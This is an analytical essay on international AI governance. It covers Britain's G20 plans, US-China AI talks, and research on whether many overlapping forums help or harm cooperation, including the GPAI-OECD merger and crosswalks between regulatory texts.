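The British government does not plan to leave out the United States and China for good. Burnham said in September that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, the government still intended to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Both the United States and China are members, and either could block a text because the group works by consensus.

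In 2019 the G20 welcomed principles based on the OECD's. This is an encouraging precedent, because a like-minded group had written the wording and a much more varied group, including China, accepted it within weeks. But the United States had already approved the OECD text. In 2027 Britain would be asking the United States to accept standards it has opposed for two years, and China to accept wording it again had no part in drafting.

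Countries are more likely to agree on common testing methods than on a single set of safety rules. American officials have stayed in the International Network, so they might accept such methods if each government could decide what to do with the results. The EU could add some support, because its leaders intend to return to AI governance in February 2027.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

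The United States and China have meanwhile been dealing with each other directly. They discussed an incident notification mechanism before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and after the summit the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

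Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

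These talks weaken the claim that the United States rejects every international arrangement on AI safety. It seems willing to make a limited deal with the one country it regards as an equal competitor. Such a deal could do more to prevent a military accident than an agreement among countries without frontier models, however many signed. But it would exclude every other country. If an AI agent built in California disrupted hospitals in both Shanghai and Nairobi, the United States might use the new channel to warn China, but neither government has promised to tell Kenya. The September and November signatories can help fill that gap themselves by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and passing on the reports that companies file with them.

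## Do many forums help or harm?

Governments have added forums for AI faster than they have agreed on rules. The organisers of the Paris summit called the result "piecemeal", as Kerry and colleagues noted, but also thought a single initiative was "not the answer". Researchers were already debating whether many forums help or harm before the Hiroshima process began, mostly by looking at how governments had organised trade, the environment and arms control.

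### One institution or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the records of centralised and decentralised governance. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment.

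A central institution has more power than separate ones. The WTO has so much influence that governments drafting environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the treaty to cover them.

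Taking part in many forums also costs more than taking part in one, because each has its own meetings, reports and secretariat. Poorer countries and campaign groups are the first to drop out.

On the other hand, large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Central institutions can also be hard to reform. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty changing its procedures in the 1990s. If everything depends on one institution and it fails, no other can make up for it.

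Wide membership can also weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that a US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI institution to face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership.

They were undecided about forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the preferred result. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also abandoned a stalled forum, which led to the Ottawa Treaty. Coordination can also turn out well or badly. Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but it took decades.

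Cihon and colleagues concluded that an institution's design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it might block better efforts. They chose one or two historical cases for each point, which suggest these conclusions but are not a fair sample. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later complained that analysts had seldom examined in detail whether models from other fields suit AI.

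One of their examples was the Franco-Canadian plan for an AI panel, which later became GPAI. The United States vetoed the plan at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. GPAI therefore exists partly because the talks changed forum.

### Distrust between states and faults in institutions

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of obstacles to cooperation. First-order problems come from relations between states. No government stands above them, so no state can be sure that the others will keep their promises, and each sees AI as a source of economic and military advantage. Second-order problems come from international institutions, which have outdated procedures, too many participants for their old ways of working, and overlapping mandates.

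Suppose the United States and China both promise to stop training a dangerous kind of model, and each suspects the other of continuing in secret. That is a first-order problem, and joining the same organisation would not solve it unless the organisation could inspect both countries. A second-order problem is one like two forums asking a company to report the same incident on different forms, which a shared form would fix.

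Fragmentation across many forums is a secondary problem and does not explain the largest disagreements over AI well. The seven G7 governments could not agree on binding rules even within a single forum. At UNESCO, 193 countries adopted a single text, but sixteen months later fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on its tools for putting the text into practice.

Roberts and colleagues call the current arrangement a "weak" regime complex. The forums sometimes use each other's work, as the G7 did when it drew on the OECD and GPAI at Hiroshima, but they mostly work apart. Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the links between the forums before creating anything new. They doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency is feasible, because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Even the atomic agency, founded in 1957,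 gained substantive powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

In a stronger regime complex, forums would align their targets, share information and have a way to settle conflicts, and an expert body would give them common evidence. Roberts and colleagues proposed the OECD as a stopgap for the expert body, preferably with a G20 mandate, because some countries regard the OECD as too European to speak for them. The OECD has since absorbed GPAI and taken charge of the Hiroshima reports. It still has no G20 mandate, and China takes part in neither GPAI nor the Hiroshima reporting.

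The main precedent for using many forums is climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments put less effort into a single central deal and more into encouraging action by cities, companies and individual states. But *Governing in Complexity*, a comparison of several policy fields, found that overlapping institutions work best within a hierarchy and when the major states agree on overall goals, and it gives climate as a clear example. The climate institutions have a UN convention at their centre, whereas AI has no equivalent, and the US government now rejects the goal of common safety rules. AI governance therefore lacks the conditions that helped climate policy's many forums work.

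Kerry and colleagues are more optimistic. They think duplication provides a backup when one forum stalls, and creates natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. The International Network is a good example of a backup, because American testers stayed in it while their government refused to sign its partners' safety texts. But these experiments are useful only if someone records the results and ends the efforts that failed. GPAI's members did this in 2024, though partly because a hosting agreement was about to run out.

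### A map of the institutions

In *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions to measure how crowded the field is. Guey and colleagues call the study the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, apparently an earlier version, lists four things to measure: how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how densely they overlap, and whether some rank above others. That version used data from 2015 to 2024.

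A 2025 study by Guey and colleagues found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differentiation by function, meaning that many institutions do similar kinds of work. The study is the best general evidence of duplication, but it does not show how much effort governments waste. Two institutions that write guidelines have the same function, but their work may not overlap at all if one advises hospitals and the other advises shipping companies.

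The concentration in Europe fits the UN's finding that most African and Asian countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives. The study's coverage ends before the UN's new panel and dialogue, China's organisation and the coalitions of 2026, so there are probably more forums now.

### Did the forums of 2023 and 2024 duplicate each other?

Having many forums created a lot of work for officials. Between 30 October and 13 December 2023, governments adopted or endorsed texts on at least six dates across the G7, the OECD, GPAI and the Bletchley summit. Canada and Japan took part in all four and could afford the staff to do so. Senegal was a member of GPAI but had no seat in the other three.

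The forums overlapped more in wording than in work. The G7's code led companies to publish reports, Bletchley led to government testing and a scientific report, and at Seoul companies promised to set risk thresholds. The most wasteful overlap was between the expert groups of GPAI and the OECD, which the merger was meant to end. The overlap between the Hiroshima code and the Seoul Commitments is less wasteful for companies, since one document can largely serve for both.

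Forums have also divided up work voluntarily. Bengio's team dropped several topics from the International AI Safety Report in 2026, partly to leave them to the UN's scientific panel.

### Did states choose the forum that asked least?

Judging by some of the membership numbers, countries may have favored forums that demand less of them. The Hiroshima Friends Group, which requires almost nothing of its members, has 66 of them, while the Council of Europe's binding convention has 21 signatories and one ratification. But countries can choose only among forums that will admit them. Kenya and Brunei, both in the Friends Group, could not have signed the convention because they did not help to draft it. At Bletchley and Seoul, the hosts chose the guests.

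American policy since 2025 fits the theory better. The United States has turned down its partners' texts on frontier safety and built Pax Silica, whose declaration contains no safety principles for developers. Cihon and colleagues had observed that the United States led most successful changes of forum, because moving an issue takes power. If a smaller country left the G7 or the summits, the discussion would probably not move with it.

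Other evidence suggests the opposite. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to more specific language on dangerous capabilities than the G7 had. Meta and xAI published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul but have not filed a Hiroshima report, even though the Hiroshima code never requires a company to stop developing a model.

Most governments seem to join many forums rather than choose between them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and describes three strategies: delaying and hedging, aligning with others selectively, and mediating between competing sets of norms. Singapore has co-chaired GPAI, backed the September call for control of frontier models, and signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. A country in that position can carry ideas between rival groups, but it can also keep its commitments light in all of them. Observers cannot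 tell which it is doing from the signatures alone.

### Did ideas pass from one forum to another?

Ideas spread easily without a central institution. The OECD's definition of AI went into EU law and the Council of Europe's convention, GPAI's ministers copied phrases from Bletchley, and legislators in California and Brussels required safety frameworks like those promised at Seoul.

Incident reporting is the main exception. The Hiroshima code, the Seoul leaders' texts and an OECD project all covered incidents, but in September 2026 Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of an incident.

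The lack of a common definition of an incident is the strongest evidence that fragmentation has done harm. Hardly anyone opposes a common definition, and writing one takes little effort compared with inspecting a laboratory. But each forum could reasonably leave the task to another because so many were interested. Distrust may also have contributed, since a government that agrees on what counts as an incident may then have to admit to one.

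### What the GPAI merger shows about consolidation

The merger of GPAI with the OECD's AI programme should have been easy, because the two already shared a secretariat, many members and a set of principles.

GPAI's merger with the OECD brought some of the savings that advocates of centralisation expect. The annual fee for countries outside the OECD fell by 63%, and two groups of experts no longer had to compete for the same work. But all the countries added at the merger were OECD members, so it did not immediately increase the presence of poorer non-member countries.

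The larger group has not agreed on stronger principles. In Belgrade its ministers could not even agree to cite UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and they have issued no joint declaration since. This is what Cihon and colleagues would predict for a body that gains members and decides by consensus. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 would have made a stronger text difficult even without the merger.

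Consolidation saved money and reduced duplication, but it did not resolve disagreements between governments. Merging the G7's work with the UN's would be far harder, because most of the UN's 193 members did not help write the G7's principles.

### Linking forums without merging them

The simplest link is a comparison table, often called a crosswalk, which sets each requirement in one text beside its nearest match in another. The French Center for AI Safety made one for the new Hiroshima questionnaire and the EU's rules. Many of the questions covered the same topics as the EU rules but did not closely match them, so a company that compared only the topics would overestimate how much of its EU paperwork it could reuse.

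Crosswalks also go out of date whenever someone revises a text, and the number of possible tables grows quickly with the number of texts. Comparing every pair of ten texts would take 45 tables. Using one of the ten as a common reference, such as the OECD principles, would reduce that to nine, but China and many developing countries would have to accept a reference they did not write.

Other proposals would have an existing forum link the others. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews several, including a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. The G20 is attractive because it includes both the United States and China, but either could block the committee's work.

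The UN's "Dialogue of Dialogues" would connect coalitions and help countries outside them use the coalitions' results. It might produce shared terms and reporting formats, which Chatham House describes as "translation keys" between different regulatory systems. With common evaluation methods, for example, a small developer in Nairobi could test its model once and show the results to regulators in several countries, instead of paying for a new certificate in each.

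A translation key helps only where both countries have a rule to translate. If Kenya required developers to report serious incidents and the United States did not, a shared form would make Kenya's reports easier to read but would not make American companies file any. The approach is most useful among countries that already regulate AI or want to.

Regional forums may offer a better starting point than the great powers. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that forums representing 62% of the world economy pursue shared safety outcomes with flexible methods suited to local needs. This flexibility makes joining easier, but it also makes it harder to check whether two countries have reached the same outcome.

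Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or the UN's board of agency heads regularly check whether the forums contradict each other, support each other and fill gaps. They thought language software could help find contradictions. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since tried language models on a similar task, but different models often gave different answers, so people would still have to read the texts. A reviewer could also report that nobody had defined "incident", but could not make a forum define it.

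The Dialogue of Dialogues also depends on the Global Dialogue, whose future is uncertain. Chatham House points out that the next secretary-general cannot abolish the Global Dialogue alone, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it a lower priority. Unless the Assembly renews its mandate, the Global Dialogue will meet for the last time in May 2027.
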